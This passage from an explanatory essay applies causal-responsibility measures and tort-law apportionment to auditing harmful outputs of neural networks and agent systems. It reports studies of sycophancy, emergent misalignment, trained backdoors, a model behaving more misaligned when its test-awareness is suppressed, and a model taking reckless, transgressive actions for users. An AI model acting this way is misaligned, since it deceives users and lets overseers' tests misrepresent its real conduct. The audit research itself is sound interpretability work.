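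With all four components on, the harmful output does not depend on A, but it does once we switch off B, so N is 1 and A's degree is 1/2. B's degree is also 1/2, because the output depends on B once we switch off A, and the same goes for C. No set of changes makes the output depend on D, so D's degree is 0. In a monotone system like this one, a component's degree is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal blocking set that contains it. The minimal blocking sets here are {A, B} and {A, C}, which each have two members.

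Engineers who diagnose faulty circuits work with similar sets. Bertossi (2026) explains in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* that a diagnosis is a set of parts whose failure would account for a wrong output. A part's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal diagnosis that includes it. Bertossi also notes that this degree is intractable to compute for machine-learning models, even when every variable is binary.

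A scores no higher than B because the formula measures how close the output came to depending on a component, not how much the component contributed. In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) quote Chockler and Halpern's description of the measure as "the extent to which there are other causes". The degrees are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 1.5 in the four-component example and to 6 in the 6–5 election.

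Halpern distinguishes responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone knew or should have known. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, the responsibility he could expect to bear given what he knew when he fired. This notion of blame is better suited to a developer deciding whether to release a model than to an attention head.

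### The Shapley value

The components' Shapley values do add up to 1. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the measure in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint project among the people involved. To apply it here, we start with every component off and switch them on one at a time in a random order. A component's Shapley value is the share of orders in which the harmful output first appears when that component is switched on. Switching on D never triggers the output, so we need only the six orders of A, B and C.

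| Order | Component that brings on the harmful output |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| A, C, B | A |
| B, A, C | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, B, A | B |

A therefore gets 4/6, or 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each and D gets 0. Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the same kind of average when they silenced many combinations of neurons in the network that played *Space Invaders*.

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, propose using the Shapley value in lawsuits with redundant causes. One of their cases has the same structure as A, B and C. A bridge collapses if the load on it reaches 16 units. A train weighs 10, and three people have separately left weights of 6, 3 and 3 on the bridge. They argue that the but-for test is too narrow because, for each person, it only compares what everyone did together with what the others would have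 done without that person. The Shapley value also counts what the person would have added to every smaller group.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions, and Ferey and Dehez think all four suit tort law. The first three are that the shares add up to the whole loss, that someone who never makes a difference pays nothing, and that people in identical positions pay the same. The fourth, additivity, means that dividing two losses separately gives the same totals as dividing them together. Suppose firms A and B destroy a fish farm worth $100,000, and firms B and C destroy another worth the same. If the firms play equal parts each time, A pays $50,000, B pays $100,000 and C pays $50,000, whether the court hears one case or two.

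Braham and van Hees reject additivity for single events. They argue that combining two situations can produce an entirely different set of causal relations, so there is no reason to expect the combined values to be sums of the old ones. Additivity makes sense for damages, since two losses have a combined price, but it is harder to say what adding two harmful outputs would mean.

### The Banzhaf index and NESS-based shares

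Political scientists measure a voter's power with the Banzhaf index, which is the proportion of the other voters' possible combinations of votes in which that voter would be decisive. B, C and D have eight combinations of on-off settings, and A is decisive in the six where B and C are not both on, so A's index is 3/4. B is decisive only when A is off and C is on, which is true in two of the eight combinations of A, C and D, so B's index is 1/4. C's index is also 1/4, and D's is 0.

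Braham and van Hees derive almost the same measure from the NESS test. They accept that a single causal contribution is all or nothing. Suppose a proposal needs 51 votes and passes with the support of two committee members, who hold 35 and 20 votes. Both members were necessary, so the one with 35 votes was no more of a cause than the other. They argue that degrees of causation come instead from the number of sufficient sets to which something is necessary.

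Leaving D aside, A is necessary to three sufficient sets: {A}, {A, B} and {A, C}. B and C are each necessary only to {B, C}. Dividing each count by their total of five gives A, B and C shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, which are the Banzhaf figures scaled to add up to 1. Including D would double every count but leave the shares the same.

If we instead count only minimal sufficient sets, A, B and C each get 1/3, because each belongs to one such set. Braham and van Hees argue against this method with the example of a five-member committee, which passes a proposal if the first member votes for it or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote in favor. The first member belongs to one minimal sufficient set and each of the others belongs to three, so the first gets 1/13 and the others get 3/13 each, even though the first could have passed the proposal alone. If we count every sufficient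 set in which a member's vote is necessary, the first member gets 11/23 and the others get 3/23 each. Auditors should therefore not rank components by the number of minimal sufficient sets they appear in.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/2 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 5/4 |
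| Share of all NESS sets | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of minimal NESS sets | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

When one person performs several actions, Braham and van Hees add up the shares of those actions. An auditor could do the same for a layer that contains several heads. If A and B were in the same layer, the layer's share would be 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. Treating the layer as one component from the start would give it a share of 1 and C a share of 0, because C can't produce the output without B.

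### What the numbers do and do not mean

None of these figures is the probability that a component caused the output, since we already know that A, B and C did and that D did not. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index average over combinations that did not occur in the run, some of which may never occur in any run.

The two averages can also fail to show whether removing a component would have helped. In another of Ferey and Dehez's cases, three firms pour 50, 30 and 30 units of poison into a salmon pond, and anything above 75 kills the fish. The first firm's poison was necessary but not sufficient, whereas A was sufficient but not necessary. Yet the firms' Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as those of A, B and C, and their Banzhaf indices match too. Degrees of responsibility do distinguish the cases. The first firm has a degree of 1, because stopping it alone would have saved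 the fish, and the other two have 1/2 each. This measure and the blocking sets themselves are therefore more useful to an auditor deciding what to remove.

The figures also depend on which outcome we measure. If we divide the harm score instead of asking whether the output appears, the Shapley values are the contributions: 2, 1, 1 and 0.5. D then gets a ninth of the total, although it had no effect on whether the model gave the harmful output.

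A standby changes the figures more drastically. Suppose E again contributes 2 whenever A is off. With E free to respond, removing any combination of the other four components never stops the output, so the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index are 0 for all of them. Treating E as a fifth component does not solve the problem, because A and E then have Shapley values of 5/12 each, and B and C have 1/12 each. E ties for first place although it did nothing in the original run. We have to freeze E at 0 to recover the original figures.

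Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use a version of the degree of responsibility that allows for frozen components:

grade = 1 / (number of components in the cause + number frozen)

Without E, the cause {A, B} needs no frozen components, so its grade is 1/2. With E present, we have to freeze E, and the grade falls to 1/3. The same is true of {A, C}, so A, B and C all drop from 1/2 to 1/3. Chockler and Halpern's formula counts changes, and holding E at the value it already had is arguably not a change. On that reading, A, B and C would each keep a grade of 1/2.

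The grade fell to 1/3 because the output became harder to prevent, although A, B and C contributed exactly what they did before. If a single operating component had nine standbys, each able to replace it, its grade would be 1/10 even though it produced the output alone. An auditor who ignored components with low grades would therefore be most likely to miss the causes of the behaviors that are hardest to prevent.

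Some philosophers doubt that causation comes in degrees. Justice Everywhere's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* argues that the appearance of degrees is an illusion and that there would be several equally plausible ways to measure them. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) argues that other things that do come in degrees can explain why people talk as if causation does. *Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas, 2021) defends the opposite view and points out that much everyday thought relies on a graded notion of causation. The five rows of figures above give the skeptics some support, since all of the measures are reasonable and they disagree about how far A is ahead, or whether it is ahead at all. An auditor can still use these figures by naming the measure and saying what it counts.

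A causal share is also different from moral or legal responsibility. In an example from Braham and van Hees, a junior officer orders soldiers to execute a prisoner unlawfully. A senior officer could have overridden the order but says nothing. The order and the silence have equal causal shares, but the senior officer is clearly more responsible.

### How courts divide damages

Courts have to divide damages even when they cannot measure how much of the harm each wrongdoer caused. In most cases with several wrongdoers, the victim has a right to full compensation. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole amount from one wrongdoer, who can then claim contributions from the others.

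Ferey and Dehez describe the Third Restatement's approach as a two-step process. A court first divides the harm by causation, as far as it can trace separate parts to particular people. It then divides what is left according to each person's responsibility. If two fires merge and burn down a house, the court can't trace any separate part of the loss to either fire, so it divides the whole loss in the second step.

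Michael Green, a law professor whom Ferey and Dehez quote, uses asbestos to show how difficult the first step can be. Suppose 100 units of exposure cause lung cancer and 21 defendants have each exposed the victim to 5 units, for a total of 105. Each defendant can say that the victim would have become ill without its asbestos. The Shapley value divides the damages into 21 equal shares. Each defendant's degree of responsibility is 1/2, since removing any two exposures brings the total below 100. These degrees add up to 10.5 rather than 1, so they can't serve as shares of the damages.

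The Principles of European Tort Law, a model code, have a simpler rule for some of these cases. If it is certain that no single activity caused all the damage or any identifiable part of it, all the likely contributors are presumed to have caused equal shares. The Shapley value also gives equal shares to the asbestos defendants, but in the salmon pond case it gives the first firm a share of 2/3.

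Scholars have proposed using the Shapley value to divide responsibility, but its ordinary version covers only causation. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, add weights for how badly each person behaved. They call a division acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it, and show that weighted Shapley values always meet this standard in their model. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that this weighted version is the mathematical counterpart of the Restatement's two steps.

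The part of the Third Restatement on remedies deals with damages when more than one cause was sufficient. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, sets out its four rules, which we can illustrate with fires:

| Causes of the same loss | Liability of the careless person |
|---|---|
| Two careless fires arrive together | both people are liable for all or part of the damages |
| A careless fire and a natural fire arrive together | the Restatement takes no position |
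| A careless fire arrives before a natural one | not liable for damage that would have occurred anyway |
| A careless fire arrives before another careless one | the first person is liable |

Sebok argues that taking no position in the second case is inconsistent with imposing liability in the first and last, because it ignores the careless person's moral responsibility. Under these rules, a person's liability depends on whether the other fire started through carelessness or naturally. A court can reasonably consider that difference, but it doesn't affect how much either fire contributed.

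### Audita's test for systems of several agents

Du and Chen have built a tort-style test into a working program, Audita. It examines groups of AI agents that send one another instructions, such as a language model directing warehouse robots, so its possible causes are messages between agents and not components inside a model. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on, and states what effect each message should have. After an accident, Audita goes through the record as follows:

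1. **Production gate:** It discards any message without an unbroken path to the harm. A command whose intended effect never happened is therefore out before any counterfactual test begins.
2. **Grade:** It finds the minimal causes among the remaining messages under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition and applies the formula above. An agent gets the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages.
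3. **Replay:** It reruns the system without the cause, holding the frozen messages at their recorded values. It reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set margin, so its mistakes should be missed causes and not false accusations.
4. **Duty:** It finds an agent culpable only if the agent was a cause and its own messages, or its failure to send one, broke a duty registered in advance.

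Du and Chen prove that in monotone systems the second step finds exactly the NESS causes. Removing a message from a monotone system can only lower the values that depend on it. Freezing other messages at their recorded values can only hold those values up, which never helps to prevent the harm. So the frozen set is unnecessary, the causes are the minimal blocking sets, and the grade is 1 divided by the size of the blocking set. This argument fails when there is a standby such as E, because E becomes more active when A becomes less active. The result also covers only whether something is a cause, since NESS by itself doesn't assign grades.

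The grade can depend on how an agent divides up its actions. Du and Chen prove that an agent can't change its grade by splitting one command into several messages that are all necessary. But if an agent sends two commands, either of which is enough to cause the harm, the only minimal cause contains both. The formula then gives the agent 1/2, whereas it would have given 1 for a single command. Splitting a component into two redundant halves has the same effect.

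The researchers tested Audita on two kinds of failure. In the live tests, a team of language-model agents solved school math problems. A planner directed three solvers, an aggregator combined their answers, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers introduced some of the faults deliberately. In the other tests, they planted accidents in a simulated robot facility. To test redundancy, they had two agents each order a robot to speed up, when either order alone was enough to bring it too close to a person.

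The table gives each method's error, which is the total difference between the responsibility it assigned and the correct figures. Single-site scoring removes one message at a time, as a but-for test does. The LLM judge is a language model that reads the log and names a culprit.

| Method | Live failures | Planted redundancy | Planted preemption | Average of five planted types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
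| Audita, with access to correct answers | 0.170 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Audita, without correct answers | 0.159 | – | – | – |
| Audita, without the duty layer | 0.408 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.367 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.833 | 0.095 | 0.452 |
| Single-site scoring | 0.408 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.433 |
| LLM judge | 0.589 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.303 |

Audita had the lowest error in the live tests and made no errors on the planted accidents. On 300 accidents that no agent had caused, it identified no agent as responsible, while the LLM judges identified one every time.

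However, the correct figures come from the same responsibility formula that Audita uses, restricted to agents that broke a duty. Du and Chen wrote a separate program to calculate those figures, so the zero errors are good evidence that Audita calculates its formula correctly. But the test can't establish whether the formula divides responsibility better than the Shapley value does, because any method that disagreed with the formula would score lower.

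Most of Audita's advantage also comes from the duty layer. Without it, Audita's error on the live failures is the same as that of single-site scoring, and its error on planted redundancy is 0.667, worse than the LLM judge's 0.500. The causal test alone assigns responsibility even to agents that followed every rule, such as one that sent the robot along its route. The Shapley baseline had no duty layer, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would do with one. Even without one, it had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111) when the agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model tested.

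The preemption result is less impressive than it looks, since single-site scoring also scored zero. In the planted case, a halt order stops one dangerous command, and a later command causes the accident. Removing the later command prevents the harm, so that command is an ordinary but-for cause. A harder test would have included a standby agent that acts only if the operating agent does not. In the facility tests, the counterfactual runs only delete recorded commands or add a halt that a supervisor should have ordered, so a standby agent could not step in.

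Du and Chen based the planted accidents on 42 public records of robot accidents, and none of those records involved overdetermination. Whenever several failures contributed, all of them were necessary. Du and Chen included redundancy because legal scholars treat it as a hard case. The records fit Kafker's view that overdetermination is rare, but Mueller expects it to be much more common in neural networks.

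Computing time is another limit. A query took 0.92 seconds with 8 interacting candidates and 62.1 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each one added. At that rate, 30 candidates would take about seven weeks. Audita's main method also needs a system it can rerun. On 184 recorded failures that nobody could rerun, a reduced version that used only the logs identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the LLM judges.

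Causal grades also need care when an agent may be malicious. Du and Chen programmed an agent to send a harmful command only if it saw an ordinary message from an innocent agent. Removing that message prevents the harm, so the innocent agent received a grade of 1 in all 600 simulated incidents. The duty layer cleared the innocent agent every time because it had broken no rule. But the verdicts depend heavily on which rules someone has registered. When the researchers changed the standard of duty but not the causal facts, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. To apply this layer to a model's components, an auditor would first have to find something inside the model that functions as a duty.

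## How well the tests serve an audit of harmful behavior

An auditor investigating a harmful output may want to know what produced it, what to remove to stop it, which components had no part in it, or what will happen on other inputs. Each question needs a different test, and the answers can involve different components. The questions are easy to confuse because ablation helps with all four.

### Four questions an auditor may ask

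In the running example, A, B, C and D are all on and contribute 2, 1, 1 and 0.5 to the harm score, which has to reach 2 for the harmful output to appear. The standby component E contributes 2 only if A is off.

| Question | Test | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| What produced this output? | NESS, or the modified Halpern–Pearl definition with E frozen | A, B and C |
| What would stop it? | minimal blocking sets, with the remaining components free to respond | A, E and either B or C |
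| Which components can the auditor clear? | switching the component on and off in every combination of the others | D |
| What will happen on other inputs? | the same tests, repeated on other prompts | depends on the prompt |

Removing A and B doesn't stop the output, because E takes over. To stop it, a developer has to remove A, E and either B or C, which lowers the score to 1.5. E did nothing to produce the output, yet every successful removal includes it.

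A single ablation shows only whether removing one component stops the output while the others can still respond, which is a narrow version of the second question. It can't show that a component is harmless. D passes the stricter test in the table because switching it on or off never changes whether the harmful output appears, in any of the 16 on-off combinations of A, B, C and E. Switching E does change whether it appears in some combinations of the other components, so the auditor can say that E did not cause this output, but not that E is harmless.

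E, which would not appear in a list of the first output's causes, may cause a harmful output on another prompt. Suppose the new prompt leaves A and B off and C and D on. E turns on because A is off, and the score is 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5. Without E the score would be 1.5, so E is a but-for cause of this second harmful output and its only cause.

### What remains after removing a direction

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, August 2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret a removal that mostly works. Jalal-Kamali gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests with a mildly inappropriate tone or emphasis. On 42 of them, the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering, which the paper calls a "derail". This behavior isn't harmful and may often be sensible, but an auditor could use the same method on a harmful behavior.

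Jalal-Kamali split the prompts into two halves. On one half, he took the model's average activation just before it derailed and subtracted its average activation just before other responses. The difference gives a direction v, scaled to length 1. On the other half, he removed that direction from the activation h at all 80 layers:

h − (h · v)v

He then swapped the halves and repeated the experiment. As a control, he removed a random direction instead.

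| Test prompts | Normal derails | Direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Other 50 | 23 | 5 | 23 |

Removing the direction stopped 14 derails in the first half of the prompts and 18 in the second, so 32 of the 44 original derails depended on it and 12 survived. Two new derails appeared, both in the first half, but they may mean little, since removing a random direction also changed the verdict on four prompts in that half.

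Jalal-Kamali concludes that the direction accounts for most but not all of the behavior. That summarizes the rate reasonably well, but it doesn't explain any of the 12 prompts where the behavior survived. On each of those, another route may already have been sufficient, a backup may have taken over, or the direction may have played no part.

A less interesting possibility is that the removal was incomplete. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 would mean they were identical, so removing one leaves about 57% of the other's length. An auditor could remove both together and see whether the surviving behavior stops. If it doesn't, the auditor could then record a continuous score and freeze the later components at their normal values, which would help reveal a standby component.

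Adding the direction at the highest strength tested raised the derail rate from 40% to 86%. This shows that the direction can produce derails, but not that it produced the derails that persisted when it was removed.

### Audits of sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied factual questions that a model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small group of early attention heads carried the opinion to the position where the model gives its answer.

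Zeroing the most influential of these heads restored the correct answer on up to 44% of the misleading prompts, and zeroing any one of them lowered accuracy on ordinary prompts by at most 6%. A single ablation can therefore find a real cause, but it missed more than half of the cases. Patching four heads with their values from the run without an opinion cut sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one comes from zeroing and the other from patching, but they suggest that several heads contribute to the sycophantic answers. In the Mistral and Gemma models the team tested, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

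These heads also did the same job on several other kinds of prompt. Eight of the ten strongest heads were the same when the questions had free-form answers, when the user disagreed in a second message, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. But only four of the ten were the same when the user asked "Are you sure?" A different group of heads seemed to suppress the model's original answer there, and an auditor who had studied only stated opinions would have missed that group.

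Removing components can also make sycophancy worse. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for heads that were important both when a model faced a user's false belief and when it judged an isolated false statement. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69% before and 70% after). The heads had been helping the model resist pressure from the user, so an auditor who ranked components by the size of their effect and ignored its direction would have wrongly blamed them for the sycophancy.

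In models with 70 billion parameters, ablating the shared heads no longer showed that they were necessary. Removing a sycophancy direction from one of these models, Llama-3.3-70B, still raised sycophancy by 27 percentage points. Pandey attributes the null result to redundancy, which is plausible. But no result could count against the heads' role if a large effect is taken to show that they are necessary and a null result that they are redundant. A better test would remove other heads along with the shared ones and check whether the effect returns.

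Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared single and joint ablations more directly. They prompted Gemma-2-9B to play characters who agreed with people for different reasons, such as warmth or fear of conflict. They then measured how much each ablation changed the model's next-word predictions. These are some of the results for the warm character:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Joint effect ÷ sum |
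|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, heads 9 and 3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 |
| Layer 22, heads 10 and 11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| Six highest-priority heads | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.18 |
| Ten highest-priority heads | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.96 |

Jain and colleagues call the first pair synergistic and the second redundant. Lawyers and philosophers use "redundant" in almost the opposite way, for causes whose removal together has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately. Heads 10 and 11 together changed the predictions less than either did alone, which suggests that they push in opposite directions.

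The measure makes the ratios hard to interpret. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the shift in the predictions. Two equal shifts in the same direction would therefore give a joint effect twice the sum of their separate effects, even if the heads did not interact, so a ratio of 1.74 is not good evidence of synergy. The measure also counts any change in the predictions, whether or not the answer becomes less sycophantic.

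### Emergent misalignment and backdoors

A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples sometimes also misbehaves on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, produced it in three copies of a small Qwen model by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy, they chose five attention heads and replaced their outputs with those the original model would have produced. The table shows how many answers were misaligned, and its last column gives the average over ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

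| Training data | Normal | Five chosen heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random sets make this much more convincing than a before-and-after comparison. But replacing five heads together can't show whether all five mattered, and the remaining misaligned answers could have any of the same explanations as the surviving derails. Haseeb and Tahir do not claim that the five heads are a complete or minimal set. An auditor could test whether the set is minimal by restoring one head at a time, and whether it is complete by replacing more heads.

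One fix may not work for every case of emergent misalignment, even though three of the five heads were the same in all three copies. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports an experiment on a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction made misaligned answers less common, but removing a direction taken from a copy trained on insecure code made them more common.

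An auditor who stops a behavior by changing activations also shouldn't assume that a permanent edit to the weights will stop it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) identified a small group of directions in Qwen2.5-14B linked to the kind of character the model is playing. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, although the model then also failed to learn the narrow behavior in the training data. Three methods of editing the weights after fine-tuning all failed. In the most precise of these tests, about 97% of the signal re-formed in the space the edit was meant to clear.

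Backdoors are behaviors that someone has trained a model to show only when the prompt contains a trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) disabled single attention heads in the layers most important to several backdoors by making each head attend equally to everything. This reduced the triggers' success rate by 38.2% to 60.2%, so testing heads one at a time would have worked well.

Ablation might have failed on the backdoors in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which make a model switch languages. Removing the heads that the trigger shared with ordinary language processing disrupted German in all three models but had almost no effect on French in the two larger ones. The paper suggests that these two models have redundant routes for French because they saw so much of it in training. If so, this is an example of Mueller's concern that ablation will miss some kinds of behavior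 more than others. But the reported ablations do not rule out that the selected heads simply matter less for French.

### When a removal reveals the harm

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the company's first to include mechanistic interpretability in its safety evaluations. In one experiment, described in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, researchers suppressed internal features linked to the model's recognition that it was being tested, which sometimes made misaligned responses more common. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that their rate rose from 0% to 8%.

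Those features did not cause a harmful output, because there was none, but they may have been preventing one. The experiment is more useful for the fourth question, because suppressing the features is a way to estimate how the model would behave in ordinary use, when it may not represent its situation as a test. The 8% is only an estimate, however, because the intervention may also have changed the model in ways that ordinary use would not.

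### Where the tests fit well

An auditor knows the network's equations and can repeat the run as often as necessary, changing one thing each time, whereas a court cannot repeat a fire with one of the sparks removed.

To repeat a run exactly, an auditor needs the same weights and software, and a record of any random choices. Jalal-Kamali collected Llama's original responses from a hosting company and then ran the published model himself. Judges gave both responses the same label on 48 of 50 prompts. If an auditor had been investigating one of the other two, they would have been explaining an answer that the model no longer gave.

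The NESS test also finds causes that the but-for test misses. This appears to matter in practice, since even the most influential head in the sycophancy results was not individually necessary on most of the misleading prompts.

### Components owe no duty

Negligence law shortens its list of causes by considering only careless conduct, which excludes the builders of a ship that sinks in a storm if they built it with care. An auditor can't shorten the list this way because standards of care don't apply to attention heads. The list would therefore still include components such as the layer that turns words into numbers, which is a cause of every answer the model gives.

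The best reply is to use a comparison instead of a duty. The auditor can compare the harmful run with a similar safe run, or the model with an earlier version that behaved well. This excludes anything that is the same in both. Haseeb and Tahir do this by replacing each head's output with the output it would have had before the harmful training.

A difference found by comparison isn't necessarily a fault, though. The opinion heads behave differently when the user states an opinion, but a useful model has to register what its users think. The fault may lie in later components that give the opinion too much weight, or in the training that strengthened the signal. When Chen and colleagues compared Llama before and after instruction tuning, the ten strongest opinion heads had more than twice the effect after tuning (0.116 against 0.051), while the heads that retrieve answers had hardly changed.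 This is evidence about how training changed the model, and the developer who trained it can owe others a duty.

Knowledge also matters to blame in law, and developers have started to look for something like it inside models. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". This finding could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to deploy the model, but it can't replace a causal test because it doesn't identify the components that produced the actions.

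### Counterweights make sufficiency harder to test

Switching off every component outside a set reliably tests the set's sufficiency only if the system is monotone, meaning that turning on more components never stops the output. Counterweights, such as certain heads in Gemma-2-2B, break this condition.

Suppose the example has another component, F, which subtracts 1 from the harm score. F was on in the original run, so the score was 3.5. With F on, B and C reach only 1. But if the auditor switches off everything except B and C, that includes F, so the score is 2 and the pair looks sufficient.

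The auditor can fix this by holding F at its actual value while testing the other components. This effectively raises their threshold from 2 to 3, because they also have to offset F. With E held at its actual value too, the rest of the system is monotone again. Its minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {A, C}, so A, B and C are still causes, and A is now also a but-for cause.

This works only if the auditor can identify the counterweights. A component may support the output through one route and oppose it through another, or change roles from one prompt to the next. An auditor who can't identify the counterweights can still test whether a particular set produces the output, but has no guarantee that a quick search will find a minimal set or that a set will remain sufficient when other components are on.

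### Almost everything can count as a cause

Suppose 100 components each contribute 1 to the score and the harmful output requires a score of 60. Any 60 of them form a minimal sufficient set, so all 100 are causes under the NESS test. A developer would have to remove 41 to stop the output. Real networks have far more components, with contributions of many sizes, so even a tiny contribution is likely to complete some set that would otherwise fall just short.

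The verdict is correct but not very useful to an auditor, especially if the list contains 200,000 neurons. None of the 20 people who push the bus over the cliff is more responsible than the others, so a report that singled one out would be wrong. The auditor can also give each component's degree of responsibility, which here is 1/41, but that doesn't help much either.

A better reply is to choose larger units. In Pandey's experiments on models with 70 billion parameters, ablating a group of heads was uninformative, but removing one direction had a clear effect. A direction can combine small contributions from many components, so the minimal sets may be much smaller. The auditor then learns less about which individual components were responsible, and a badly chosen direction may include components that played no causal role.

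This is the most serious limit on using the NESS test on single neurons. If no reasonable choice of units gives short sets, the auditor should report that the output came from a widely distributed computation rather than publish a list of almost every unit.

### One output says little about a tendency

A correct verdict about what caused one output may not hold for the next. In the example, the second prompt's output had a different cause from the first's, and "Are you sure?" involved different heads from a stated opinion.

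The same test on the same prompts can give opposite results in different versions of a model. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested Pythia-160M at different stages of training on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They replaced the model's internal state at the second mention of the repeated name with random values. This raised the margin in favor of the correct name from −0.75 to 0.17 early in training, but lowered it from 3.79 to −0.34 at the end. An auditor who had concluded from the early version that this state worked against the correct name would have been wrong about the finished model.

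One defense of the tests is that an investigation into one incident is supposed to explain that incident, just as a court decides who caused a particular fire without predicting the next one. An auditor who wants to know about a tendency can repeat the test on many harmful outputs and count how often each component is a cause.

The count is only as good as the choice of prompts, which should differ in kind as well as in wording.

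### A procedure for an audit

The following procedure combines the tests. It assumes that the auditor can read and change the model's activations.

1. Decide which of the four questions the audit has to answer. Before running any tests, write down the harm, the threshold, the components and the replacement value.
2. Reproduce the output with the same weights, software and random choices, and save the activations. If the output doesn't come back, stop and find out why.
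3. Choose a similar safe run or an earlier version of the model. Patch components in both directions between the harmful case and the safe one to make a shortlist, and add some components that had no visible effect.
4. Ablate each component on the shortlist by itself. Record both the answer and a continuous score, and note whether the harm went down or up. Treat components whose removal increases the harm as possible counterweights.
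5. Hold the possible counterweights and standbys at their saved values. Test pairs, then run a greedy search in many different orders to find sufficient sets and blocking sets. Compare each result with random sets of the same size from the same layers.
6. Shrink each sufficient set until every member is necessary. Check that its members have the same activations as in the original run. If they do, report them as causes of this output.
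7. To find out what would stop the output, let every remaining component respond freely and search for blocking sets again. Check the effect on unrelated tasks.
8. Clear a component only if it made no difference in any combination tested, and say how many combinations that was. Describe the others as unresolved.
9. Repeat the tests on new prompts, including different kinds of prompt, and report how often each finding holds.
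10. Test any permanent fix again after further training. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) offers a design for this, in which researchers remove up to 50 features linked to deception, retrain the model, look for deception again and repeat the cycle.

For the example with components A to E, the finding could read:

> The model gave a harmful answer to this prompt, scoring 4.5 against a preset threshold of 2. A, B and C were causes of the answer. A was sufficient alone, and B and C were sufficient together. E contributed nothing, but it replaced A whenever the auditor removed A. Removing A, E and either B or C stopped the answer, and removing fewer components did not. D did not affect whether the harmful answer appeared in any of the 16 combinations of the other components. Removing a component meant setting its contribution to zero. These results apply to this prompt and this version of the model.

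The auditor could write this because the example is small enough to test completely. The evidence from a real model will usually support less. From Haseeb and Tahir's results for the model trained on financial advice, an auditor could write:

Replacing the outputs of five attention heads with those from the original model reduced the share of misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% on nine prompts. Replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. The five heads therefore contributed to the misaligned answers as a group. The test does not show that each head was necessary, that other components played no part, or that the same heads would matter on other kinds of prompts.
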